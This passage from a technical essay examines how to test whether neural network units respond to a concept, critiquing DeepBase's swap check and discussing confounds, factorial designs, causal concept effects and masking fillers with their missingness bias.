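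Sellam and colleagues count this case among the false positives that the check helps to identify. But if their explanation is right, the selected units do respond to nesting level and are just not unusual in that respect. Comparing the scores with 0 as well as with each other would help settle this. High scores for both sets would suggest that the whole network responds to nesting level, while scores near 0 for both would mean that the swaps revealed no response in either.

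### Did the trained units detect the character 4?

Sellam and colleagues point out that the third hypothesis is ambiguous, because the trained units could respond either to the nesting level or just to the character 4. They found no difference between the two kinds of swap and took this to suggest that the units recognise the character.

A unit that detects the character 4 should indeed react equally to both swaps, since each of them removes the 4. A unit that is active when exactly four parentheses are open should stay active when another number replaces the 4, because the parentheses have not changed. It should become inactive when "(" replaces the 4 and opens a fifth parenthesis. A third kind of unit, however, also shows no difference between the swaps:

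| What the unit responds to | 4 | Another number | "(" | Δᵇ | Δᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The character 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Exactly four open parentheses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Four or more open parentheses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

No string in the language has more than four open parentheses, so the training labels are the same for "exactly four" and "four or more" and don't favor either. A "four or more" unit tracks the nesting level but would still produce the null result. The sizes of the changes would distinguish it from a character detector, which changes a great deal on both swaps, while the "four or more" unit hardly changes on either. Sellam and colleagues report that the changes were indistinguishable but do not give their sizes.

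The values in the table also assume that the units behave on the edited strings as they do on ordinary ones. Under the grammar, every string consists of any number of 0s, an opening parenthesis, any number of 1s, another opening parenthesis, and so on up to any number of 4s, followed by four closing parentheses. This determines which symbols may come next:

| Position in the string | Possible next symbols |
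|---|---|
| At level i below 4, before the next opening parenthesis | the digit i, or "(" |
| At level 4 | 4, or ")" |
| After the first closing parenthesis | ")" until all parentheses are closed |

After 0(1(2((, for example, only 4 or ")" may follow. The baseline swap might produce 0(1(2((3, which has a 3 at level 4. The treatment swap produces 0(1(2(((, which has a fifth open parenthesis. The grammar cannot produce either string, so nothing like them appeared in the training data, and the network's units may behave unusually on them.

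Another version of the DeepBase paper gives a different rule for levels 0 to 3, which requires a digit before every opening parenthesis and allows several groups in a row. Its rule for level 4 is the same, so both swaps still produce impossible strings.

Different replacements would not have solved the problem, because the check needs three different symbols at the same position and the grammar allows at most two. The parenthesis test had the same difficulty, because replacing "(" with ")" or the reverse always breaks the rules in the table. Its selected units still separated the two kinds of swap, so impossible strings do not always spoil the check. In the original *LSTMVis* language, either parenthesis or the correct digit may come next at levels 1 to 3, so the parenthesis hypothesis could be tested there without breaking any rules.

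The way Sellam and colleagues trained the units provides a better argument for their reading. By default, DeepBase takes its hypothesis functions from a parse tree, a diagram of how the grammar produced a string, and assigns 1 to every character under a chosen node. The node r₄ covers only the 4s, because the surrounding parentheses belong to the rule for r₃. If the researchers used this default, "the level is 4" and "the character is 4" had identical labels on every string, so the auxiliary loss rewarded both equally. Detecting the character is also easier, because it requires no memory of earlier parentheses. The trained units therefore probably did detect the character, but the swaps add little evidence for this.

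Recurrent units can track nesting. In a network with two layers of 300 units, *LSTMVis* shows several units that were active on the characters "(4" and also at an empty pair of parentheses on level 4, which contains no character 4. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes a network trained on six interleaved kinds of parentheses, in which six of the eight hidden units acted as separate counters. Both findings come from plots of the units' values, without swaps, and neither network had an auxiliary loss that could favour the simpler solution.

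### Other causes of a null result

Even with ordinary strings, a noisy unit that responds to a concept can fail the check if the researcher uses too few prefixes. Suppose the treatment swap causes the larger change at 80% of prefixes. With five prefixes, a one-sided sign test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the treatment swap wins at all five, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 20 prefixes, 15 wins are enough, and the probability of getting at least 15 is about 80%. Sellam and colleagues do not state how many prefixes they used for the trained units.

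A unit can also be saturated. The recurrent network in this experiment passes its internal values through tanh, a function whose output stays between −1 and 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. An edit that lowers the input to tanh from 1 to 0 reduces the output by 0.76, but one that lowers it from 3 to 2 reduces the output by only 0.03. Measuring the change before tanh as well as after it would reveal a response hidden by saturation.

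The information may also be spread over many units, each changing very little. This could be true of the 372 verb units in the translation model. Suppose a treatment swap shifts each of them by 0.1 standard deviations and their noise is independent. No single unit would stand out, but the average over all 372 would shift by 0.1 × √372 = 1.9 times its own standard deviation. A researcher could test for this by applying the swaps and measuring how much the classifier's combined output changes.

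A p-value above 0.05 can mean either that the unit does not respond or that the test is too weak to detect the response. A confidence interval for the difference between the swaps is more informative. If the unit's activation has a standard deviation of 0.3, an interval from −0.02 to 0.02 makes any sizeable effect unlikely, while an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is consistent with an effect larger than that standard deviation.

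### Keeping the 4 and changing the level

Both swaps in the level-4 test removed the character 4. Keeping the 4 and changing the nesting level would directly separate a response to the character from a response to the level, but the experiment had no such condition. Sellam and colleagues required in Luigi that the other hypothesis functions stay the same. If "the character is 4" were one of those functions, this requirement would call for such an edit. The edit would have to change earlier symbols, which DeepBase's fixed prefix does not allow.

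The table lists some strings for this test. The researcher measures the activation at the last character of each string, and the two right-hand columns give the activation expected from a character detector and from a unit that tracks level 4.

| String so far | Level | Possible under the grammar | Character detector | Level detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0(1(2((4 | 4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 0(1((3(4 | 4 | yes | 1 | 1 |
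| 0(1(2(34 | 3 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 0(1(2(( | 4 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0(1(22( | 3 | yes | 0 | 0 |

The first three strings all end in 4. Changing the first string into the second alters earlier symbols but not the level, so it serves as the baseline edit. Changing the first into the third lowers the level to 3, so it serves as the treatment edit. A level detector should react only to the treatment edit, and a character detector should react to neither. If the unit tracks the level, this test should therefore show a difference, whereas the original test relied on finding none. However, the grammar still doesn't allow the third string, because a 4 can occur only at level 4.

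The last two strings avoid this problem. Both are possible and end in "(", and they differ only in the sixth symbol, which puts the first at level 4 and the second at level 3. A level-4 detector should be active only on the first, provided the hypothesis function counts the parenthesis that opens level 4 as part of that level. A unit trained on labels that are 1 only for the 4s themselves would be inactive on both.

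Even a clear difference between these two strings could come from a unit that counts opening parentheses and ignores closing ones, because in this grammar the number opened and the number still open are the same until the first closing parenthesis. The *LSTMVis* language allows a test that separates the two counts, because "(((" and "()((" each contain three opening parentheses, but only two are still open at the end of the second string.

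## When may the difference be credited to the concept?

A researcher can attribute a difference between treatment and baseline swaps to the concept only under five assumptions:

1. The treatment swap and the baseline swap differ only in the concept.
2. The hypothesis function labels the edited inputs correctly.
3. Some possible input separates the concept from the correlated feature.
4. The edit changes the property that the hypothesis is about.
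5. The inputs in the test represent the inputs that the conclusion covers.

### Swaps that change more than the concept

A simple model of a unit shows what happens when the first assumption fails. Suppose that

activation = αh + βz,

where h is 1 if the symbol carries the concept and 0 if it does not, and z is 1 or 0 in the same way for a correlated feature. The weights α and β give the strength of the unit's response to each. Let Δh be the change in h on the treatment swap, and let Δzᵗ and Δzᵇ be the changes in z on the treatment and baseline swaps.

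- The treatment swap changes the activation by Δᵗ = αΔh + βΔzᵗ.
- The baseline swap leaves h as it was, so Δᵇ = βΔzᵇ.
- Subtracting one from the other gives Δᵗ − Δᵇ = αΔh + β(Δzᵗ − Δzᵇ).

The term αΔh is the response to the concept, and the rest is error. The error is zero if the unit ignores the feature or if both swaps change the feature by the same amount, so the feature does not have to stay constant during the test.

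Function words are grammatical words such as "and", "of" and "the". A unit that detects them and does not respond specially to conjunctions has α = 0 and β = 1. The table gives Δᵗ − Δᵇ for this unit and three others. The baseline swap is always "and" to "or", which changes neither h nor z.

| What the unit responds to | α | β | "and" to "chicken" | "and" to "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
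| Function words | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Both, equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Conjunctions positively, function words negatively | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

With "chicken" as the treatment word, the function-word unit gets the same result as the conjunction unit, so it wrongly passes the check. Replacing "and" with "of" reveals the error, because "of" is also a function word. In the last row, the unit wrongly fails because the loss of a function word exactly offsets the loss of a conjunction. For a linear unit, the test with "chicken" measures α + β and the test with "of" measures α alone, so the researcher can work out both weights.

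Choosing the treatment words at random does not remove the error either. If half of them are function words, Δzᵗ averages −0.5, and the function-word unit still shows a difference of −0.5.

Selecting units by correlation would usually exclude a function-word unit before the check. If 500 of 1,000 tokens are function words, including all 100 conjunctions, the unit's correlation with "conjunction" is only 0.33. In the same sample, a unit that detects a broader category containing every conjunction can reach a correlation of 0.8 only if the category covers at most 47 other tokens. The greater risk therefore comes from features that nearly coincide with the concept, such as "word that can join two names", which also covers "plus" and "versus". Selection by a classifier gives less protection, because a group of units can together predict conjunctions well even if each correlates with them only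 weakly.

### Wrong labels on edited inputs

A program that labels conjunctions can relabel the edited sentence, but human annotations are usually fixed. Sellam and colleagues allow hypothesis functions based on image collections such as COCO and ImageNet, in which people have marked the objects. If a researcher paints over a dog, the annotation still marks those pixels as "dog". The edit then looks like a baseline edit even though it removed the concept, and the activation of a unit that detects dogs changes strongly.

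Programs can also mislabel words. A function that checks words against a list of the seven coordinating conjunctions labels "for" as one in "He paid for lunch", where it is a preposition. Such errors usually make a real response look smaller. Suppose that a conjunction unit has α = 1 and β = 0, that 20% of the supposed baseline swaps actually remove the conjunction, and that 10% of the supposed treatment swaps keep it. The average change is then −0.2 for baseline swaps and −0.9 for treatment swaps, so the difference is −0.7 instead of −1.

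The most careful solution is to have people label the edited inputs again. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) did this for restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote 2,299 OpenTable reviews to change one aspect of the visit: food, service, ambiance or noise. A review could be positive, negative or silent about each aspect. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled each text, and for 99% of the edits the majority label matched the intended change. The labels cover only these edits, however, so a researcher who wants to try a new one has to collect new labels.

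### Features that no input can separate

Every query in the collection begins with SELECT, so the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the unit responds to the keyword or to its position. Because SQL allows one query inside another, the researcher can edit an input to include a second SELECT in the middle and see whether the unit responds there.

Definitions place a firmer limit on which edits are possible. Every coordinating conjunction is a function word, so no edit can produce a conjunction that is not a function word. The researcher can still separate the two properties by using a function word that is not a conjunction, such as "of". The third assumption fails completely only if two descriptions agree on every possible input, as "the word 'and'" and "the letters a, n, d between two spaces" do. These describe the same property, so there is no further question of which one the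 unit responds to.

The hard cases lie in between, where only inputs absent from the network's training data separate two properties. One such input is a string in the parentheses language with a 4 outside nesting level 4.

### Edits that miss the property

Replacing one symbol does not change a property that earlier symbols determine. In the expression ((1+2)), the nesting depth of the seven characters is 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1. Replacing the plus sign with a minus sign or a digit leaves the depth at 2, so even a perfect depth detector would not react. A null result from such an edit therefore cannot show whether the unit tracks depth.

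Sellam and colleagues describe two ways of labelling a pair of parentheses, and swapping a single character is a suitable test for only one of them. In the "signal" version, only the two parentheses get the label 1, so replacing one of them with a digit changes its label. In the "time" version, every character from the opening parenthesis to the closing one gets a 1. Replacing a character in the middle with a digit leaves its label unchanged, so it is as hard to test as a letter inside a comment.

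A word's grammatical role often depends on the words before it. In "Yesterday the cat", the word "cat" is most naturally the subject, and in "Chase the cat" it is the object. Replacing "cat" with "dog" changes neither role. To test a unit that supposedly detects grammatical objects, the researcher can leave "cat" in place, change the first word, and measure the activation at "cat". Changing "Yesterday" to "Today" is the baseline edit, and changing it to "Chase" is the treatment edit.

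A fixed prefix would rule out effects from earlier words, but here the treatment edit also puts a verb before the noun. A unit that fires on any noun after a verb would therefore pass the test. The phrase "Having slept, the cat" is a control because it has a verb before "cat" but keeps "cat" as the subject.

### Contexts that the test leaves out

In many units, the effect of changing a concept depends on the context, although the linear model assumes that it is the same everywhere. Suppose a unit responds to conjunctions only when they join names. If every test sentence resembles "He watched Rick and Morty", removing the conjunction might lower the activation by 0.80 each time, and the unit would pass the test easily. But if only 30% of the conjunctions in the corpus join names, the average effect of removing a conjunction across the corpus is 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24. The test therefore supports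 a claim about conjunctions between names, but not about conjunctions in general.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines a causal effect relative to a background context, because in a nonlinear system the effect of one cause depends on the values of the others. To support a general claim, a researcher should therefore draw the test sentences from the text that the claim covers. The researcher should also compare results across types of sentence, because an average can hide the fact that a unit responds strongly in a few contexts and not at all in the rest.

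### The two-by-two design

The researcher can vary the concept and a correlated feature separately and look at all four combinations. For conjunctions and commas, four ordinary sentence openings are enough. The researcher measures the activation at the last word of each.

| | After a comma | Not after a comma |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | He waved, and | He waved and |
| Other word | He waved, then | He waved then |

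Statisticians call this a factorial design. Eberhardt and Scheines mention factor experiments in *Interventions and Causal Inference* as an extension of the single-treatment experiments that Ronald Fisher described in 1935. The next table gives two concept effects, each calculated as the activation on "and" minus the activation on "then", once with the comma and once without it.

| What the unit responds to | ", and" | "and" | ", then" | "then" | Concept effect with comma | Concept effect without comma |
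|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Words after a comma | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both, each adding half | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the combination | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the two concept effects are equal, the concept and the comma act independently. If they differ, the unit's response to one depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. A test that used only sentences with a comma could not distinguish the combination unit from a conjunction unit, since the concept effect is 1 for both. The "either one" unit would also fail this test, because a conjunction changes its activation only when there is no comma.

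Both mistakes are likely in practice. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, 90 of the 100 conjunctions follow a comma. The correlation with "conjunction" is 0.94 for the combination unit and 0.95 for the "either one" unit, compared with 0.89 for the pure comma unit. If the researcher edits conjunctions drawn at random from these data, the combination unit has an average concept effect of 0.9 and looks almost like a conjunction detector, while the "either one" unit averages 0.1 and appears to fail the test. With equal numbers of sentences in the four cells, both would average 0.5, and the difference between the two columns would show why.

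An interaction can also come from the last step of a unit's calculation. Many networks pass a sum through the function max(0, x), which replaces negative values with 0. A unit with activation max(0, h + z − 1) responds only when both properties are present. But the sum h + z − 1 is 1 with both properties, 0 with either one alone and −1 with neither, so the conjunction adds 1 to it with or without the comma. A researcher who also measures this sum can tell whether the interaction is already present in it or arises only when negative values are replaced with 0.

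When the concept implies the feature, one of the four cells is empty. Every conjunction is a function word, for example, so the researcher has only three kinds of word to test, such as "and", "of" and "chicken". A conjunction unit gives 1, 0 and 0 on these words, and a function-word unit gives 1, 1 and 0. The empty cell does no harm here, because "conjunction and function word" means the same as "conjunction".

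### Conditions from the theory of interventions

Philosophers and statisticians call a change to one variable an intervention if it can show what that variable causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for an intervention, drawn from 2003 work by the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. In the swap test, the supposed cause is the concept, the effect is the unit's activation, and the intervention is replacing a symbol.

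| Condition | What it requires of a swap | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention alone determines the cause | The new symbol settles the label | A letter in a comment, whose label depends on the earlier /* |
| It affects the effect only through the cause | The new symbol changes the activation only through the concept | "chicken", which also removes a function word |
| It shares no cause with the effect, except through the supposed cause | The choice of swap does not depend on anything else that affects the activation | Treatment swaps in long sentences and baseline swaps in short ones |
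| It leaves other causes of the effect unchanged | The rest of the input stays the same | An editor who rewrites the whole sentence |

The encyclopedia illustrates the third condition with a barometer. Setting the dial by hand does not cause a storm. But an experimenter who first looks up the air pressure and sets the dial to match will find that low readings precede storms. DeepBase prevents the equivalent mistake by making both swaps after the same prefix.

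Researchers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than its target. Eberhardt and Scheines use the term for interventions that change two variables in a correlated way, and warn that their results about discovering causes do not hold in general for such interventions. Replacing "and" with "chicken" is fat-handed because it removes a word that is both a conjunction and a function word. The baseline swap corrects only for the side effects that both swaps share.

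Eberhardt and Scheines also distinguish "structural" from "parametric" interventions. A structural intervention overrides everything that normally influences a variable, as when a coin toss decides who gets a drug. A parametric intervention adds to the normal influences, for example by giving everyone an extra $10,000 of income a year. Income still depends on education and family background, so correlations those factors produce remain.

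A word swap is structural, because the researcher inserts a conjunction whether or not the preceding words make one likely. This breaks the link between conjunctions and commas, but it also produces unnatural sentences. If the researcher keeps only the natural-sounding swaps, the inserted word again depends partly on the context. Keeping a prefix only if both its baseline and its treatment swap sound natural at least ensures that the two sets of swaps have the same contexts.

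### Causal concept effects

Research on classifiers has turned the same ideas into a standard measure. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of a concept C on a classifier's output f as

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

I is an image, E is the average over images, and "do" means setting the concept to the given value instead of selecting images that already have it. The definition uses a classifier's output for f, but f can also be a hidden unit's activation.

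The motivating example is a bicycle classifier trained on images in which cars and bicycles often appear together (correlation 0.8). If the classifier does not rely on cars, removing them from the images barely changes its output. A correlation-based method may still identify cars as a reason for the classification.

Goyal and colleagues trained a network to classify artificial images of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green, so colour was a good clue to the class. They then changed each bar's colour but kept its position and width. The network's classifications did not change, and the causal effect of colour was zero. But colour's score was 1.0 under TCAV, a method that looks for a direction in the network's activations associated with a concept. When the colours were balanced between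 the two classes, the TCAV score for colour was also zero.

This experiment needed no baseline swap, because the researchers controlled the program that drew the images and could change the colour alone, so Δzᵗ in the linear formula was zero for every other feature. Few natural images allow a change to one feature alone. Measuring the effect of the concept "male" on a classifier for doctors, for example, would require replacing each male doctor with a woman in the same clothes and position. Goyal and colleagues use a generative model to approximate such edits, and note that the model may also add cars when generating bicycles.

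The measure also depends on how the images are produced, which restates the fifth assumption. Goyal and colleagues point out that pasting a fixed picture of a car into a scene differs from how cars come to appear in street photographs. The two processes may give different effects for the same classifier.

Their definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, and they warn that this can fail for mutually exclusive concepts, such as parts of speech. For a concept with several values, they define the effect for a pair of values. A researcher could therefore report the change from conjunction to preposition separately from the change from conjunction to noun. An average over all parts of speech would mix the informative comparison with "of" and the misleading one with "chicken".

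Abraham and colleagues measured such effects with text. They took BERT, a language model from Google, and trained it further to predict a review's star rating. For each pair of reviews, they subtracted the model's output on one version from its output on the other, then averaged the differences. They also calculated how much the same edits changed the ratings people gave. The table shows the average effect, in stars, of changing an aspect from negative to positive.

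| Aspect | Effect on human ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model has captured the real effects. It gets the order of the aspects right, although it reacts to service 45% more strongly than the human raters do.

The effects also depend on what the original text says. Deleting a negative remark about food raised the human rating by 1.37 stars, while deleting a positive one lowered it by 1.02. A single figure for "the effect of mentioning food" would hide these opposite changes.

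The pairs used in these comparisons differ in the label of one aspect and agree on the other three. Sellam and colleagues set the same requirement for Luigi, where the other hypothesis functions must stay the same, and it has the same weakness here. In a simplified example from the study, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Only the label for food changes, but the edit also removes an "and" and adds a comma, so a unit that detects conjunctions would react too.

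The collection can still provide a baseline for testing hidden units. To test a unit that supposedly responds to opinions about food, a researcher could use a food edit as the treatment and a noise edit of the same review as the baseline. A person writes both edits, but only the food edit changes the label under test. Both edits should change a similar amount of text, since the unit could also respond to the amount of rewriting.

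### Can an edit ever change one concept alone?

One objection to the whole approach is that no edit to natural text or a photograph changes only one concept. Abraham and colleagues' measurements of the restaurant reviews support this objection. They measured how much each edited review differed from its original, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1. The results clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, so some editors had to rewrite most of a review to change one opinion.

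Part of the problem is unavoidable because a word consists of letters, so replacing a conjunction also changes the spelling. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* describes a similar problem for mechanisms and their parts, where every useful intervention is fat-handed because it changes more than one level at once. It proposes accepting such interventions if they change exactly one variable at each level. By this standard, the change of letters in a word swap is acceptable. The accompanying changes in the word's length, frequency and fit with the sentence are not, because these are all variables at the level of the word.

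The reply is that the researcher does not need a perfect edit to reject a particular alternative explanation. With several correlated features, the linear formula becomes

Δᵗ − Δᵇ = αΔh + Σⱼ βⱼ(Δzⱼᵗ − Δzⱼᵇ),

where the sum has one term for each feature zⱼ. If the treatment word and the baseline word agree on a feature, its term is zero and the feature cannot explain the difference. The researcher can go through the suspected features and find a matching word for each. The table does this for "and" in "He watched Rick and".

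| Replacement for "and" | Function word | Up to three letters | Can follow "He watched Rick" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "or" (baseline) | yes | yes | yes |
| "chicken" | no | no | no |
| "hen" | no | yes | no |
| "with" | yes | no | yes |
| "at" | yes | yes | yes |

If the activation falls when "with" is substituted, the unit does not simply detect function words, and if it falls when "hen" is substituted, the unit does not simply detect short words. But the activation of a unit that responds only to short function words would also fall in both cases, because each replacement lacks one of the two properties. Only "at", which has both, would reveal this, because the activation would not fall. Matching one feature at a time therefore rules out each feature as the sole explanation but not their combinations, so a control that matches several features at once is more informative.

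Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A full factorial design with the concept and four suspected features has 2⁵ = 32 cells, and many of them have no suitable word. Real texts that match on the suspected features can be used instead. Abraham and colleagues tried this as a simple baseline for predicting how an edit would change a model's output. They replaced the edited review with another customer's review that had the same predicted labels for all four aspects. None of the more elaborate explanation methods they tested did better overall, even though the two reviews could differ in anything the labels didn't cover.

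Controls can rule out only the features that someone has thought of. Using many different words gives some protection against the others, because an unknown feature can match the concept perfectly only if all the baseline words have it and none of the treatment words do. If each word had an unrelated feature with a probability of one half, four baseline words and ten treatment words would fit this pattern about once in 16,000 cases. The researcher still has to match the words on features that conjunctions usually share, such as shortness, because the calculation does not apply to them.

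## What should replace the part of the input that is removed?

Some concepts, such as the keyword SELECT, have no suitable pair of swaps, and a dog in a photograph is not even a single symbol that a researcher can exchange for another. The alternative is masking, which removes the part of the input that carries the concept, either by deleting it or by covering it with a neutral filler. The check then has four steps:

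1. Run the hypothesis function to find the positions that carry the concept, and record the unit's activations on the original input.
2. Cover those positions with the filler, run the network again and record the change, Δᵗ.
3. Go back to the original input, cover an equal number of positions that do not carry the concept, and record the change, Δᵇ.
4. Repeat this with many inputs and compare the two sets of changes.

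For the keyword SELECT, the treatment covers its six letters and the baseline covers six other characters. The covered positions no longer hold their original symbols, so the researcher has to compare a summary of the unit's activations, such as their sum over the whole input.

The two edits here happen at different positions, unlike in a swap test, so the researcher has to choose the baseline position carefully. The table gives the summed activation of two invented units on "The cat and the dog slept", assuming that neither unit reacts to the filler.

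| What the unit responds to | Original | "and" covered | "cat" covered | second "the" covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Function words | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If the baseline covers "cat", both units appear to respond to conjunctions. Covering "the" instead shows which unit responds to function words, because that unit's sum falls as much as it does when "and" is removed.

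### Occlusion in image networks

Masking began with images, where researchers call it occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and ran an image classifier at each position. For each photograph, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture. In one photograph, the channel's activation fell when the square covered a Pomeranian's face. In a photograph of a car, the channel responded to lettering on the car, while the classifier's output depended most on a wheel.

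Zeiler and Fergus covered each region of the image in turn with a square and looked at which one mattered, so the other positions served as the baseline. They did not use a hypothesis function to choose where the square went. In the more general check by Sellam and colleagues, the hypothesis determines which edits to make.

A second experiment by Zeiler and Fergus is closer to the masking check because it compares chosen parts with random ones. They covered the same part of the face in five frontal pictures of dogs and recorded whether each activation in a layer rose or fell. If the network represents "left eye" consistently, covering the left eye should raise and lower the same activations in all five pictures. In the fifth layer, the measure of disagreement between pictures was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for random parts of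 the dog. In the seventh layer the gap was much smaller, with 0.068 to 0.069 for the three parts and 0.073 for random ones. The experiment used only five pictures, and the measure describes a whole layer rather than a single unit.

### What each filler removes and adds

A filler should remove the concept without adding anything the network responds to. No filler does this completely, and many produce an off-distribution input, which is unlike those the network was trained on and may make its units behave unusually.

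| Filler | What it removes | What it adds | Off-distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The content and its place | New neighbours, and a shift of later positions in text | Sometimes, as when a sentence becomes ungrammatical |
| Mask token | The word, but not its place | A symbol with an effect of its own | Yes, unless training included the token |
| Black or grey patch | Colour and texture | Sharp edges and a flat shape | Usually |
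| Random pixels | Colour and texture | Edges and a noisy texture | Usually |
| Blur | Fine detail, but not colour or rough shape | A smooth area | Less so, since photographs have blurred areas |
| Mean value | The difference from the average | A typical value | Yes for a flat patch, less so for a number in a table |
| Sample from the data | The original content | Whatever the sample shows, and a visible join | Only in how the pieces fit together |
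| Inpainted or rewritten passage | The original content, unless the generator restores it | Content that the generator considers plausible | Least, apart from the generator's own errors |

Colour patches can leave the concept partly in place. If a researcher blacks out only the pixels annotated as "dog", a black dog-shaped patch remains, and a unit that responds to the outline of dogs may not change at all. A rectangle hides the outline but also covers some background. The baseline can also fail if it blacks out areas that are already black. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans regardless of what they contained, and some were already black. Such a baseline changes nothing, so any unit that reacts to black patches would seem to respond to the concept.

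Random pixels were an early attempt to improve on the grey square. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016), they lower the risk of accidentally adding a feature that the network detects. The average colour is another common choice, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that replacing an input with a mean or any other fixed value does not necessarily remove information. In a table of medical data, for example, the average blood pressure is a normal reading, so a unit that detects normal blood pressure would respond to the replacement.

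Deletion avoids these problems where the network allows it. Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber built a tool that deletes single words from a language model's input and shows how the activations for the other words change in each layer. In their example, deleting a noun most affected the words grammatically linked to it, such as a preposition that referred to it. Deleting a word can therefore change a unit's activation at other positions. The usual alternative for text is the mask token. BERT was trained to predict words hidden by this token, so the token already appeared in its training inputs. Sridhar and colleagues tested a Llama model from Meta and instead used the string "UNKWORDS", which the model has to process as ordinary text.

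Convolutional image networks slide their filters over a complete rectangle, so any region removed from a picture has to be filled with something. Vision transformers instead cut the picture into patches and turn each into a token that includes its position, so a researcher can drop the tokens for one region and run the network on the rest.

The last two fillers in the table replace the removed part with other image content. A patch from a randomly chosen picture is unrelated to its new surroundings, so it breaks the usual correlations but leaves a visible join. An inpainting model avoids the join by filling the gap to match the rest of the picture. However, the most plausible filling for a gap on top of a dog's body is another dog's head, so the researcher has to instruct the model to leave out the concept and run the hypothesis function again on the result. Sridhar and colleagues warn that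 generative fillers are complex and can introduce artefacts of their own.

### How much do fillers distort a network's behaviour?

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the effect of covering parts of an image and called it "missingness bias". They removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. They blacked out the squares for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and dropped the corresponding tokens for ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size.

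As Jain and colleagues blacked out more of each picture, ResNet-50 increasingly sorted the pictures into a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It made these errors because a photograph with black squares scattered over it looks like a crossword. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least important regions first, and once they had covered 25% of the picture, its predictions had little to do with what the picture showed. ViT-S kept its original prediction even with large parts missing, and when the prediction did change, the new class was usually related to the old one.

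The two networks differ in design as well as in filler, so this comparison alone does not show how much of the improvement comes from dropping tokens. Jain and colleagues got some further evidence by retraining both networks on pictures with half of the squares removed at random. This made ResNet-50 much more stable but hardly changed ViT-S, as one would expect if missing tokens had not disturbed it before.

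Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias as a Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let p be the share of original inputs that the network assigns to a class, and q the share of masked inputs. The bias is the sum of q·ln(q/p) over all classes. If a network labels half of the original scans "tumor" and half "healthy", but 90% of the masked scans "healthy", the bias is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. In their brain-scan experiment, the network shifted towards "healthy" in this way although the tumor was still visible. The measure misses changes that cancel out, because if equal numbers of scans change in each direction, the shares stay the same and the bias is 0.

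Both studies measured predicted classes. A prediction depends on many units, so whether it changes does not reliably show whether a particular unit's activation changed. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, measured the units directly. For each channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG19, another image classifier, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a random patch from other pictures into a corner of each. The average activation on the original pictures was 2.98.

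| Side of the square patch | Average activation | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 2.84 | 5% |
| 48 pixels | 2.68 | 10% |
| 64 pixels | 2.41 | 19% |

The drop grows roughly in proportion to the patch's area, so a small patch from the data disturbs these units only a little. Sridhar and colleagues also report that missingness bias depends strongly on the fraction of the input removed. A researcher should therefore cover no more of the input than the concept requires.

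### Does covering an equal area elsewhere correct for this?

The baseline in the masking check is supposed to absorb the filler's own effect. Suppose that removing the concept lowers a unit's activation by α, and that the filler adds an effect φ, which may differ between the two regions. Then

Δᵗ = −α + φᵗ, Δᵇ = φᵇ, and Δᵗ − Δᵇ = −α + (φᵗ − φᵇ).

The filler's effect cancels if it is the same in both regions. The effect often differs, because a black patch in the middle of a picture hides more of the scene than one in a corner. Matching the regions in shape, area and distance from the centre makes the effects more similar.

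Matching does not help when the filler alone switches the unit off. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 on a picture and cannot go below 0, and a black patch anywhere lowers it to 0. Both changes are then −0.9, so the unit fails the check even if it responds to the concept. The large effect of covering irrelevant regions in ResNet-50 suggests that this could happen in practice. Researchers should report the baseline changes as well as the difference, so that readers can see whether it did.

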